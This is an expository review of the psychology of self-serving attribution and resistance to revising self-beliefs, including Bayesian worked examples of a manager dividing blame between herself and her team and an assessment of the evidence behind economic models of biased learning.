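# Self-Serving Attribution and Resistance to Revising Self-Beliefs as a Basis for Models of Biased Learning

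## What is claimed, and what unbiased learning would look like

Self-serving attribution is the tendency to credit oneself for success more than one blames oneself for failure. Psychologists have reported for decades that people do this and that they are reluctant to lower their opinion of their own abilities. Some economic models build on these findings by assuming that a person's belief about her own ability stays fixed or changes slowly, while her beliefs about the outside world move freely with the evidence. It is unclear how far the findings support that assumption, partly because an unbiased person can appear biased.

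Suppose a manager runs a project with a new team, and it does worse than she expected. She may be a weaker manager than she thought, the team may be weaker than she thought, or they may all have had a bad quarter, but she sees only the one result. If she decides the fault lies mostly with the team, that could be vanity, but it could also be sensible if she has known her own work for twenty years and the team for two months.

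### Three claims

An attribution is a judgement about what caused a result, and psychologists sort these causes into internal and external ones. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, count abilities, skills, traits and effort as internal, and other people's actions, luck, and circumstances such as the weather or the economy as external. In one of their examples, a worker who wins a promotion credits hard work and skill, while a worker who misses one blames an unfair boss.

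An attribution concerns a single result. A self-belief, meaning a person's belief about her own ability, is something she carries into the next project, and the two need not move together. The manager can blame herself for the failure and keep her self-belief whole, if what she blames is a lack of effort. She can also blame something external and think no worse of the team, if what she blames is luck. So three claims that often run together in discussions of the subject each need evidence of their own:

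- People explain their successes and their failures differently, taking credit for the former and refusing blame for the latter.
- People resist revising their self-beliefs, above all downward.
- People readily revise their beliefs about external causes, such as a teammate, a task or a market.

Shepperd and colleagues argue for resistance with the example of a student who fails an exam. She can give up the idea that she is smart, or she can decide that the test or the teacher was unfair, and they expect her to keep her view of herself. The claim about external causes usually gets the least argument. It tends to be inferred from resistance, on the grounds that a manager who will not think worse of herself has to think worse of somebody else. That doesn't follow, because she can blame bad luck instead.

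Economists have used all three claims, in different combinations. Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam, in *Investor Psychology and Security Market Under- and Overreactions* (1998), start from self-serving attribution. Their investors hold private information about securities, and their confidence in it shifts asymmetrically as their investments do well or badly. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018), use the other two claims. The person in their model is certain that his ability is higher than it is and never revises that belief, but he uses every result to revise his belief about an external cause. They defend the fixed self-belief partly because it keeps the model simple and partly because, in their reading of the psychological research, people are extremely reluctant to revise their self-views downward. The two models draw on related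 findings but make quite different assumptions, since the investors do revise their self-belief, though asymmetrically.

### What overconfidence means

Heidhues and colleagues describe the person in their model as overconfident, a word that researchers use in at least three ways. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish them using the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five answers right when he got three has overestimated his score. A student who thinks she got the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has ranked herself too high. People can also be too sure of their answers. When asked for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the right number, they give one so narrow that it contains the number less than half the time.

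People can overestimate their own performance while underestimating how it compares with other people's. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes each and asked them to estimate their scores before seeing the answers. On hard quizzes, students overestimated their scores, guessing 1.50 out of ten on average when the actual average was 0.71. On easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their scores, guessing 8.64 when the average was 8.86. Errors about rank go the other way, and on hard tasks people tend to believe, wrongly, that they did worse than others. From here on, overconfidence means overestimating one's own ability, regardless of how one judges other people's.

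Moore and Healy explain this without appealing to vanity. A student who has only a rough feeling for how a quiz went should guess a score somewhere between that feeling and what she expected beforehand, so on an unexpectedly hard quiz her guess will be too high. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues report in *Managing Self-Confidence* that critics have raised a similar doubt about the wider evidence on self-beliefs, pointing out that it may be consistent with ordinary Bayesian updating. Judging this requires knowing what the manager would do under ordinary updating.

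### How an unbiased manager divides a surprise

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how to revise beliefs. Take each possibility, multiply its prior probability (the probability one gave it before) by the probability it gave to what actually happened, and rescale so that the results add up to one. In the manager's case, let

output = ability + circumstances + noise.

Ability is her own lasting contribution. Circumstances are the lasting external part, chiefly the team. Noise is whatever changes from one result to the next. Before the project she has a best guess for each part, and her uncertainty around each guess follows a normal distribution. The three uncertainties are independent. The variance measures how unsure she is. It is 1 for ability, 4 for circumstances and 5 for noise, so she is fairly sure of herself and much less sure of the team.

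Now the output comes in 4 below what she expected. The shortfall is the sum of her error about herself, her error about the team, and the noise, so its variance is 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. Because these are independent and normal, her best guess for each is its share of the variance times the shortfall. Her estimate of her own ability therefore falls by 1/10 of the shortfall, or 0.4, and her estimate of the team falls by 4/10, or 1.6. She attributes the remaining 2 to noise, which doesn't change her beliefs. Moore and Healy use the same formula for their quiz-takers, who divide a surprising score between the ease of the quiz and their own performance.

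Bayes' rule requires a manager who starts with those uncertainties to mark the team down four times as much as herself, though someone watching her might well call it an excuse. Revising the external belief more is rational when one was less sure of it to begin with.

If output had been 4 above expectation, the same manager would have raised her estimate of herself by 0.4 and of the team by 1.6, giving the team most of the credit just as she gave it most of the blame. A biased manager might instead move her self-belief by 0.4 after a failure and by 1.6 after an equally large success. No choice of starting variances would make both of those changes unbiased.

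The normal case is unusually tidy, and the same logic can look more lopsided when beliefs concern yes-or-no questions. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, studies what happens when two beliefs together predict one thing and the prediction fails. His formula can be applied to a manager who is 90% sure that she is good at her job and 50% sure that her team is good, where a project succeeds if and only if both are true. If the project fails, her confidence in herself drops from 90% to about 82%, and her confidence in the team drops from 50% to about 9%. Gershman argues that this robustness does not come from motivated reasoning, which is reasoning biased towards a conclusion one would like to reach. He does not deny that motivated reasoning exists, but he thinks it isn't needed to explain why firmly held beliefs survive bad news.

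His examples from astronomy are a good reason not to read too much into the pattern. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was responsible. Astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier then explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, but this time the theory was wrong. The reasoning was the same in both cases, and only further evidence could show which time it had failed.

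Unbiased learning does not require an accurate starting belief. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, a working paper published in 2021 as *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases*, compare two managers who think equally well of an employee but differ in what they think of themselves. Suppose the project needs both people to be skilled. After a failure, the manager who is convinced of his own skill concludes that the employee is almost certainly unskilled. The manager who thinks himself unskilled learns next to nothing about the employee, because he expected the failure anyway. If one skilled person is enough, the manager who thinks himself unskilled lowers his opinion of the employee, and the confident one learns little. In both cases, the confident manager believes his own ability made little difference to the failure.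 Both managers apply Bayes' rule correctly. An observer who knew that the confident manager was wrong about himself would see self-serving attribution, but it would come entirely from that manager's prior.

### Why more results don't settle it

More results from the same team would not settle this. If the results go on averaging 4 below the manager's original expectation, the variance of the average noise shrinks from 5 to 5 divided by the number of results, and the rest of the shortfall still goes to the two lasting causes in the same ratio as before.

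| Results so far | Fall in ability estimate | Fall in circumstances estimate | Average put down to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Five | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Endless | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |

In the limit she knows the sum of ability and circumstances exactly and predicts her output correctly, but she still doesn't know either one separately. The variance of her belief about her ability has fallen only from 1 to 0.8, and no further results from the same team can reduce it. Any pair of revisions that adds up to 4 fits the record equally well, so her prior beliefs alone determine how she divides the 4 between ability and circumstances.

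This matters most when her prior was wrong. Suppose the team is exactly as good as she thought, and the whole shortfall arises because she overestimated her own ability by 4. Even after endless results, she still overestimates her ability by 3.2 and now underestimates the team by 3.2. The two errors cancel, so the results will never surprise her. An error of 4 is four standard deviations under her own prior, so she began much too confident in her estimate as well as too high. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove a general version for projects that either succeed or fail. In a stable setting, two people with different self-confidence who see the same endless record come to agree on how often they will succeed but still disagree about why.

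Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Duhem pointed out that when a prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of a group of hypotheses is wrong, but not which one. Someone who wants to think well of herself can use the same ambiguity to protect her self-beliefs. *What to Blame?* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2024) argues that uncertainty about more than one cause gives self-serving bias extra degrees of freedom. The manager could shift the whole 4 onto the team, and nothing in the record would ever contradict her.

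The manager can separate the causes if one of them changes. If she gets a new team, drawn afresh from the same pool, she keeps her ability but leaves the old circumstances behind. Suppose she stays with each team long enough for the noise to average out. Four teams whose results average 4 below expectation would lower her estimate of her ability by 2, and sixteen such teams would lower it by 3.2, because sixteen bad teams in a row are much less plausible than one. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq show that regular changes of setting also eventually remove overconfidence in their model.

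All of this depends on the manager having some doubt about her own ability. The fixed self-belief that Heidhues and colleagues assume is the special case in which the variance on ability is zero, so she attributes none of the surprise to her ability. After a single result 4 below expectation, such a manager lowers her estimate of the team by about 1.8 and attributes the rest to noise. With unlimited results averaging 4 below expectation, she lowers it by the full 4. Working with new teams doesn't change her belief about her ability, so she will conclude that sixteen teams in a row are bad.

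For a long time, this manager would be hard to tell apart from one whose prior on her own ability has a very small variance, say 0.01. After ten teams that averaged 4 below expectation, the second manager would have lowered her estimate of her own ability by only about 0.1. After four hundred such teams she would have lowered it by 2, and she would eventually reach the truth.

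## The case that people protect their self-image

Many psychologists would accept that an unbiased manager may blame her team for a bad result, but they doubt that unbiased reasoning explains most cases of people blaming others. On the motivational view, a bad result threatens a manager's self-esteem, so she picks the most flattering explanation that is still plausible.

### The most flattering explanation that still fits

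The idea goes back to Fritz Heider's *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), which laid the ground for research on attribution. According to Heider, the reason a person settles on has to fit the person's wishes and plausibly explain the facts. Suppose the manager can think of four explanations for the failed project: she planned it badly, a rival sabotaged it, the team lacked experience, or she had flu in the week that mattered. Sabotage would suit her very well, but nothing points to it. Bad planning fits the facts, but she would hate to believe it. That leaves the team's inexperience and the flu, and she can choose either without denying anything she saw.

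The plausibility condition limits the bias. Shepperd and colleagues stress that people can't believe whatever they like about themselves, because they need evidence to support it. In *Attributing the Causes of Group Performance*, Forsyth and Schlenker (1977) describe flattering explanations as less likely when the situation is unambiguous, when onlookers know the person's history and could contradict her, and when later events could prove her wrong. If a manager stays with one team, her results do little to limit the bias, because they fit any division of the blame and she can believe whichever one she prefers.

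People's wishes can also affect how much evidence they require. Shepperd and colleagues draw on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's idea that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome conclusion but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager accepts good news about her ability once she thinks it 60% likely to be true, but bad news only at 95%. Evidence that makes a conclusion 80% likely then changes her mind only if the conclusion flatters her. She can feel objective throughout because she weighs the evidence each time. Enough bad results would still convince her, so on this account people are slow to accept bad news about themselves but can do so.

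When Heider wrote about wishes, he meant more than the wish to look good. In *Balance Theory, Unit Relations, and Attribution*, Crandall, Silvia and colleagues (2007) argue from his books and notebooks that he saw attribution partly as a way of keeping one's feelings about a person consistent. We treat a friend's rudeness as unintended because rudeness conflicts with our liking for the friend. Heider also suggested that someone might hesitate to accept a present from a person he hates because he wants to keep his hate unmixed with gratitude. If people treat themselves as they treat others, someone who likes herself will explain away her failures. But someone who dislikes himself should explain away his successes, whereas the wish to look good would lead him to take credit for them.

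### How large the difference is

The largest summary of the evidence is *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004), which pooled 266 studies with 503 independent effect sizes. The average d was 0.96, and nearly all the samples showed effects in the self-serving direction.

The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose people rate the cause of a result on a scale from 1 (entirely other people or circumstances) to 7 (entirely themselves). If their ratings average 5.2 for successes and 4.0 for failures, with a standard deviation of 1.25, then d is (5.2 − 4.0)/1.25, or 0.96. Researchers usually call a d above 0.8 large.

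A d of 0.96 also means that if we draw one explanation of a success and one of a failure at random, the success will have the more internal explanation about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between successes and failures. This assumes that the ratings follow normal distributions with the same spread.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases* (Allen, Robson and colleagues, 2019) similarly pools 69 studies of organised sport, with 10,515 athletes. The athletes were explaining real results that they cared about. The table gives the main averages from both reviews, with d converted in the same way.

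| Whose explanations | d | Chance that the success has the more internal explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.96 | 75% | Mezulis and colleagues |
| US samples | 1.05 | 77% | Mezulis and colleagues |
| Other Western samples | 0.70 | 69% | Mezulis and colleagues |
| Asian samples | 0.30 | 58% | Mezulis and colleagues |
| People with depression | 0.21 | 56% | Mezulis and colleagues |
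| Athletes on their own results | 0.62 | 67% | Allen and colleagues |
| Athletes on their team's results | 0.63 | 67% | Allen and colleagues |
| Athletes on their own share in a team result | 0.28 | 58% | Allen and colleagues |

Supporters of the motivational view have an explanation for the variation across cultures. Shepperd and colleagues cite research in which people in Western countries tie their self-worth closely to personal achievement, while people in East Asia do so much less. A personal failure would then threaten an American student more than a Japanese one, and the American would have more reason to explain it away. Shepperd and colleagues add that people in Eastern cultures seem more inclined to protect the group, crediting its successes to teamwork and blaming its failures on impossible deadlines. People in these cultures also rate themselves above average on traits such as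 loyalty and cooperativeness, while Westerners do so on independence and originality.

The figure for depression is harder to interpret. Depressed people may have lost a defence that others have, or they may expect to fail and so see nothing to explain away when they do. People with a low opinion of themselves generally still show a self-serving bias, but a weaker one. Shepperd and colleagues suggest that such people want praise as much as anyone but have trouble believing it.

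The last row is the most relevant to models of a manager and her team, since it concerns how a person divides a joint result between herself and the others. Its average is also the smallest of the three for sport, and Allen and colleagues had only four effect sizes for it, compared with 40 for athletes' own results. They also found some publication bias, which usually means that studies finding a difference were more likely to be published, so the true averages are probably somewhat lower.

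*Self‐Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings*, an earlier review of sport by Mullen and Riordan, reports separate effects for the different causes that athletes name. Across 91 tests, the effects were moderate for ability and for the general contrast between internal and external causes, but small for effort, task difficulty and luck. So athletes credit their ability for wins more than they blame it for losses. They show much less bias about luck and task difficulty, which fits poorly with the idea that they shift blame from their ability to a particular external cause.

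### What the averages leave open

A large d shows that people explain successes more internally than failures, but not that they refuse blame. In the seven-point example, people rated their failures at 4.0, the middle of the scale. If they had rated successes at 6.2 and failures at 5.0, d would still have been 0.96, even though they would have blamed mostly themselves for their failures.

Duval and Silvia (2002), in *Self-Awareness, Probability of Improvement, and the Self-Serving Bias*, note that researchers consistently find people crediting themselves for success, but that after failure people blame themselves in some studies and circumstances in others. To explain the mixed results, they propose that when people's attention is on themselves, they accept blame for a failure they think they can put right, and look for an external cause when they see little chance of doing better. If they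 are right, people take credit for success (self-enhancement) more dependably than they refuse blame for failure (self-protection), which depends on the situation.

*Immune to Situation* (2017) reports the opposite. Its participants considered interpersonal events with clear causes and still avoided blaming themselves for the bad ones, especially when they had acted themselves. They showed no matching tendency to take credit for good events. A camera meant to make them more self-aware made no difference. Avoiding blame when causes are clear is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people need ambiguity to flatter themselves. But assigning blame when one person hurts another differs from explaining a poor exam result, and people may work hardest to avoid moral blame.

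Mezulis and colleagues define the bias as giving more internal, more stable and more global explanations for good events than for bad ones. A stable cause is one that will last, and a global cause is one that affects many parts of life. A student who attributes a good mark to her intelligence and a bad mark to lack of sleep therefore shows the bias, even though both causes are internal. This broader definition is an advantage for studying self-beliefs, because intelligence, unlike one bad night, is relevant to the next exam.

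Even so, d measures how people explain results, and it can't be converted into a measure of how far they revise their beliefs. The student may sincerely say that the exam was unfair and still think a little less of herself. Conversely, a manager with a fixed self-belief might show no self-serving attribution when results surprise her, because she would credit the team for good surprises and blame it for bad ones. People who eagerly take credit for unexpected successes therefore contradict the assumption of a fixed self-belief.

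### Signs of a motive

Averages such as these don't show why people give the explanations they do. Miller and Ross argued in 1975 that expectations could produce the same pattern without any wish to look good. Defenders of the motivational view therefore need evidence that people's explanations change when the threat to their self-image changes.

Campbell and Sedikides (1999), in *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, conducted a meta-analysis of earlier experiments on fourteen factors that might make the bias larger or smaller, including the importance of the task, whether the person chose it, how well they expected to do, and their self-esteem, mood and status. Campbell and Sedikides classed one end of each factor as more threatening to the self and predicted that the bias would be larger at that end. The meta-analysis supported this prediction.

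Shepperd and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Miller that shows the effect of importance. Participants explained their results in more self-serving ways when they heard that the test had well-established validity than when they heard that it was new and of unknown validity. A low score on a valid test is stronger evidence about the person who gets it, so she has more reason to protect her self-image.

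The evidence from the fourteen conditions together is less clear-cut than that. An account based only on expectations would also predict a difference according to how well people expect to do, and self-esteem affects what people expect. Campbell and Sedikides explain all the conditions with one idea, which is attractive, but some of the results would look the same if the idea were wrong. Conditions like the importance of the task are better evidence.

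Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, created threats to self-esteem experimentally. People tend to think that success takes the qualities they have, so an outgoing person might say that good therapists are outgoing. In one experiment, participants who played a therapist were more self-serving in what they said a successful therapist needs than participants who only watched. The two groups presumably had similar qualities to begin with, so their existing beliefs about themselves are unlikely to explain the difference. Across three studies, Dunning and colleagues found such self-serving theories when participants' self-esteem was under pressure but not otherwise.

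A person's reaction to bad news also depends on whom it is about. In a meta-analysis, Gaertner, Sedikides and Vevea found that people more readily deny threatening information, and more readily accept flattering information, when it concerns them as individuals rather than as group members. But Allen and colleagues found that athletes were just as self-serving about their teams as about themselves, perhaps because a team that someone trains with every day feels more personal than most groups.

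People could also be managing the impression they make on others. A manager who tells her boss that the team let her down may privately know that she was at fault, in which case her excuse has no effect on what she learns. Shepperd and colleagues accept that this happens, and some of the evidence they cite suggests that people adjust their explanations to the audience. Socially anxious people, for example, took more responsibility for failure when they expected experts to evaluate them immediately. But an audience can also make people more modest. In one study, participants claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when they thought the whole group would see them, and in Japan researchers have found less self-serving attribution in public than in private. At least in these cases, people were not giving the flattering explanation to impress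 others.

### Joint work and memory

Researchers usually can't tell whether a particular person has claimed too much credit, because they don't know how much she deserved. Ross and Sicoly, in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), avoided this problem by asking husbands and wives separately how much of the responsibility for various household activities was theirs. If he says 60% and she says 70%, at least one of them is claiming too much. The shares that couples reported tended to add up to more than 100%.

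Ross and Sicoly were cautious about attributing this to vanity. Spouses also claimed too much responsibility for unwelcome things, such as causing arguments, though the excess was smaller than for desirable ones. Someone who wanted only to look good would have claimed less than her share of the arguments. Ross and Sicoly attributed much of the effect to memory. A husband remembers taking out the rubbish because he was there, but he missed many of the things his wife did. A wish to look good might explain why the excess was smaller for unwelcome things, but most of the overclaiming can be explained without it.

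Memory can protect self-image more directly, when people forget unflattering information about themselves. Sedikides and Green, in *On the Self-Protective Nature of Inconsistency-Negativity Management* (2000), gave participants a bogus personality test, then a list of flattering and unflattering things it supposedly showed they were likely to do. Participants later recalled more of the flattering behaviours, but only when these bore on traits central to how they saw themselves. The difference disappeared when the list described another person, so unflattering behaviours aren't simply harder to remember. People may pay less attention to unflattering information about themselves in the first place.

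Selective forgetting could therefore make people resist bad news without any biased attribution. Suppose the manager has had ten results, five that were 4 above what she expected and five that were 4 below, so that the average is exactly what she expected. If she forgets two of the bad ones, the remaining eight average 1 above expectation. She can then apply Bayes' rule correctly and still come to think too well of herself, and further results won't correct her if she keeps forgetting at the same rate. The laboratory evidence comes from a different situation, though. The participants were recalling a list of hypothetical behaviours, whereas a manager whose project has failed has colleagues, accounts and perhaps an angry client to remind her.

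### Refusing to think less of oneself

The claim that matters most to economists is that people will not lower their self-beliefs. They often cite Baumeister, Smart and Boden's *Relation of Threatened Egotism to Violence and Aggression* (1996) for it. This review of research on violence argues that violence comes less from low self-esteem than from a high opinion of oneself that somebody disputes. To explain why such disputes make people so angry, Baumeister and colleagues say that "people are extremely reluctant to revise their self-appraisals in a downward direction".

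Baumeister and colleagues conclude from earlier research, not from tests of their own, that avoiding a loss of esteem is the clearest pattern in the field. They draw on two groups of psychologists who disagree about much else. One group holds that people want the most favourable view of themselves they can get, and the other that people want to keep whatever view they have. The first expects people with a low opinion of themselves to welcome praise, and the second expects them to resist it. But both expect people who think well of themselves to resist criticism. Baumeister and colleagues also cite experiments in which people with high self-esteem responded to failure by raising their aims, which suggests that they had not lowered their estimate of their own ability.

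Agreement between rival camps is a good reason to believe that the reluctance exists, but it is little evidence of how strong the reluctance is. Baumeister and colleagues think that people who hear an unflattering judgement generally prefer to reject it and get angry with whoever made it, rather than accept it, think less of themselves, and feel sad or anxious. They don't claim that people always reject it, and some people in their own examples accept it. In research on envy that they cite, people who envied someone became hostile only if they went on believing that they deserved what the other person had, and not if they accepted that they were inferior.

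Baumeister and colleagues expect the most defensive people to be those whose high opinion of themselves is uncertain or changes from day to day. They expect someone who is certain of a good quality to be relatively untroubled when others deny it. In their account, the defensive person gets angry to head off a revision of his self-belief that he would find painful. He would have no need to do that if the belief could not change, so a model with a fixed self-belief would not predict this pattern.

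Baumeister and colleagues also use "self-esteem" to mean more than a belief about ability. For them it covers any favourable overall view of oneself, including pride, honour and a sense of superiority, and many of the threats they discuss are insults. People can question the motives of someone who insults them, but they can't do this with a disappointing sales figure, which also concerns only one skill. They may well defend their honour more fiercely than their estimate of how well they forecast sales.

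Most of the review is also about reactions, such as whether people become angry, withdraw, take risks or aim higher. Someone can be furious at a criticism and still partly believe it. To find out whether people believe bad news about their ability, a researcher has to ask them what they think of their ability before and after they get it, as economists have since done in experiments on good and bad news.

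## The rival explanations: expectations and consistency

A manager who blames her team for a failed project may be protecting her self-image, but psychologists have challenged this motivational view with two other explanations. She may have expected the project to succeed and blamed the team because it was the part she knew least about. Or she may resist any evidence that contradicts what she already believes about herself, in which case she would also resist praise if she thought herself a poor manager. All three explanations fit a confident manager who blames her team, but they make different predictions about people who think too little of themselves.

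### Failure as the surprise

Most people start a task expecting to do well. Shepperd and colleagues explain this partly by how people plan, since people can more easily imagine one route to success than the many ways a plan could go wrong. People also tend to remember good experiences better than bad ones, which makes their record look more encouraging than it was.

When a result matches what someone expected, she has no reason to look for its cause. She attributes it to whatever made her expect it, usually her own ability and effort. A disappointing result does make her look for a cause, but she is unlikely to suspect her ability and effort, because they were her reasons for expecting success. So she credits herself for her successes and blames external causes for her failures, even if she doesn't care how either reflects on her.

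Differences between men and women offer some evidence for the expectations explanation. Several early studies found men more self-serving than women, but they may have used tasks, such as a dart game, at which men expected to do better. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel and men expected to do badly, women showed the larger bias. If the difference came from men's greater need to think well of themselves, men should have shown the larger bias on both kinds of task. The motivational view can still explain the reversal if people care more about doing well at things they think they are good at.

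### What Miller and Ross found

Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued for the expectations explanation in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality: Fact or Fiction?* (1975), a review of the early experiments. Later writers often cite it as the source for the self-serving bias, but Miller and Ross found little support for the bias in its most general form.

People may take credit for success (self-enhancement), refuse blame for failure, or do both. Comparing successes with failures can't separate the two, so researchers also need a neutral result. Suppose the players of a competitive game claim, on average, 45% of the responsibility for the result after a success, 35% after a neutral result and 25% after a failure. Success raises the share by 10 points and failure lowers it by 10, so both parts of the bias are equally large. If the players had also claimed 35% after a failure, they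 would have shown only self-enhancement. Even with a neutral result, nobody knows what share the players deserve. A player who loses to a strong opponent may be right to give the opponent most of the credit.

A well-known experiment by Johnson and colleagues (1964) seemed to show both halves of the bias. People taught arithmetic to pupils they couldn't see. If a pupil who had started badly improved, the teachers credited their own teaching, and if he kept doing badly, they blamed the pupil. Miller and Ross did not accept this as bias. Suppose a teacher explains multiplication in a new way and the pupil's score rises from two out of ten to eight. Her teaching changed and so did the score, which is some evidence that the teaching helped. If the score stays at two whatever she tries, her teaching seems to make no difference, and the pupil's aptitude is a natural explanation. A teacher with no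 vanity could reach both conclusions. She might still be wrong in the second case, because the score would also stay at two if all her explanations were bad.

Miller and Ross offered three explanations for self-serving patterns that do not depend on a wish to look good:

- People expect their actions to succeed, and they accept responsibility more readily for results that they expected.
- People see a closer link between what they do and what happens when they are steadily improving than when they constantly fail, as the teachers did.
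- People misunderstand what it means for a result to depend on their actions, and pay too much attention to the times when they acted and got what they wanted.

An invented example shows how the last of these works. A manager holds an extra meeting in 20 weeks out of 40, and her team hits its target in 15 of the weeks with a meeting and 15 of those without. The meetings make no difference. But if she thinks only of the weeks with a meeting, she sees 15 successes and five failures, and concludes that her meetings work. To find her mistake, she would have to think about the weeks without a meeting, which are easy to overlook.

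Miller and Ross concluded that the experiments gave some support for self-enhancement after success, but that the rival explanations might account for it without assuming a self-serving motive. They found only minimal evidence of self-protection after failure.

### How economists use the review

This verdict is awkward for the economists who cite it. In the model of Heidhues and colleagues, a person blames an external cause when results disappoint him. They describe this as formalising "part of the self-serving attributional bias documented by Miller and Ross", but Miller and Ross thought this half of the bias had hardly any support.

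The mistake is less serious because Heidhues and colleagues also cite the research that followed the review, much of which is more favorable to the claim. In 1979 the psychologist Miron Zuckerman reviewed the evidence again and found self-serving effects for both success and failure in most types of experiment, though not all. He thought that motives explained these effects better than the way people process information. By then Michael Ross had helped to produce evidence against the 1975 conclusion. Sicoly and Ross (1977), in *Facilitation of ego-biased attributions by means of self-serving observer feedback*, told 70 women that they had succeeded or failed on a test of social sensitivity and asked how responsible they felt. They reported both self-enhancing and self-protective biases, which they thought would be hard to explain without a motive. The large pooled averages, which came later,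 don't separate taking credit for success from refusing blame for failure, and findings still differ on how reliably people refuse blame.

The model also doesn't need the motive that Miller and Ross doubted. The person in it blames the external cause only because he expects too much and treats his own ability as known, which is close to Miller and Ross's first explanation. Heidhues and colleagues mention the expectation account too, but cite other authors for it. Miller and Ross's review is a poor source for the claim that real people reliably blame failure on something else, though it would have been a good one for how the person in the model reasons after a failure.

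More seriously, Miller and Ross give no reason why the high expectation should last. Most people in the experiments they reviewed faced a task once or a few times, while the person in the model keeps the same expectation of himself however often he is disappointed. If people simply start out expecting too much, enough failures in enough different settings should correct them. Heidhues and colleagues point out that many people remain overconfident after plenty of chances to learn about themselves, and they take this as a reason not to model a person who learns correctly and eventually reaches the truth. Something must therefore keep the belief high, but their observation doesn't identify what. It could be a wish to look good, selective memory, or years spent in a setting where the person can't separate his own contribution from everything else.

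### Can explanations reveal a motive?

Gifford Weary Bradley replied to Miller and Ross in 1978 by widening the definition of self-serving attribution. She argued that people try to protect their public image as well as their private self-esteem, and that sometimes the best way to do so is to accept blame. A manager who tells her boss "that one was my fault" may come across as honest and secure, while one who blames her staff risks looking petty. If so, Miller and Ross were wrong to count experiments in which people accept responsibility for failure as evidence against a self-serving motive.

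The wider definition makes the theory harder to test, because if blaming the team and blaming oneself can both be self-serving, neither answer shows whether the manager has a motive. It also moves the subject away from learning, which depends on what she believes and not on what she tells her boss. To affect learning, the bias has to appear in private. In *The self-serving attributional bias*, Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon gave people a test that they had reason to care about, and had some explain their results publicly and others privately. The self-serving pattern appeared in the private conditions. So people weren't only managing how they looked to others, though they could have sincerely blamed the test because they had expected to do better.

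In 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that experiments of this kind could not settle the dispute, because each side could explain almost any result the other produced. In Miller's 1976 experiment, for example, people were more self-serving about a proven test than an unproven one. This looks like clear evidence of a motive, because a low score on a proven test ought to make an unbiased person blame herself more. But someone who favours the expectations explanation could reply that failing the proven test would be more surprising, because people expect to do well on a proven test of something they think they are good at, but have little idea how an unproven test will go.

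Anderson and Slusher (1986) followed Tetlock and Levi's suggestion to work out precisely how people arrive at explanations. They proposed that people first select the general knowledge that seems relevant to a result, then use it to choose an explanation. In this model, making people care about a result affects which knowledge they select. A student who badly wants to be good at maths might think about how exams go wrong, while an indifferent one might think about who is good at maths. Each then reasons normally from what has come to mind, so it makes little sense to ask whether the bias comes from motive or from reasoning. Shepperd and colleagues also reject that choice, and add that people's high expectations may themselves come from wishful thinking.

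A model of learning still needs to distinguish these explanations, because expectations can concern anything, including other people. If expectations cause the bias, a manager with high expectations of a colleague should protect her opinion of the colleague in the same way as her opinion of herself. If the bias comes mainly from wanting to think well of herself, she should protect her opinion of herself more. Comparing beliefs about oneself with beliefs about a stranger is therefore more informative than asking people to explain their own results.

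### Holding on to a self-view, good or bad

Reluctance to change one's mind is distinct from both wishful thinking and high expectations. In *The Totalitarian Ego*, Greenwald (1980) lists "beneffectance", taking responsibility for good results but not bad ones, and "cognitive conservatism", resisting changes to one's beliefs, as separate biases. He thinks both help people keep their knowledge organised, and he sees the same habits in scientists who defend an established theory. Someone with only cognitive conservatism would defend a low opinion of herself as firmly as a high one.

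William Swann's self-verification theory treats consistency as a motive in its own right. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, argue that people want others to confirm what they firmly believe about themselves, because this confirmation makes life predictable. A woman who is sure she is bad at sport may find praise for her tennis unsettling, since it suggests that she doesn't know herself. The praise could also cause practical trouble if it gets her picked for the team. Swann and colleagues think that people want both praise and confirmation, but often choose confirmation when the two conflict over a firmly held negative view of themselves.

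To test this, Swann and colleagues recruited 43 female students and told them that a computer was analysing their personalities. Each participant ranked five attributes by how much she wanted to hear about them: intellectual ability, sport, looks, art and music, and social skills. Half gave first place to the attribute they considered their best, and only 5% gave it to their worst. Participants also chose two of six questions about each attribute. Three invited a flattering answer, such as "What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?", and the other three were about problems. On average, participants chose 1.30 flattering and 0.70 unflattering questions about their best attribute, and 0.75 flattering and 1.25 unflattering questions about their worst. The researchers report that people made these choices whether their general self-esteem was high or low.

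The shift is fairly modest compared with random choice, which would on average produce one question of each kind. The wording may explain part of the shift. Each question assumes that there is something to report, so a student who is bad at sport might reasonably skip the one about her greatest asset. Or she might ask about her problems because she wants to fix them. Swann and colleagues reply to the last point that people are keener to confirm the self-views they are most certain of, whereas someone trying to learn should ask about the ones she doubts.

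Their point about certainty seems to conflict with Baumeister and colleagues, who expect people to be most defensive when their high opinion of themselves is shaky. Both can be right if certainty makes people seek more agreement but react less to criticism. A manager who is sure of her skill may choose colleagues who share her opinion and ignore the occasional critic, while an unsure one gets angry with him. The confident manager is then more like a person with a fixed self-belief, even though the unsure one reacts more strongly.

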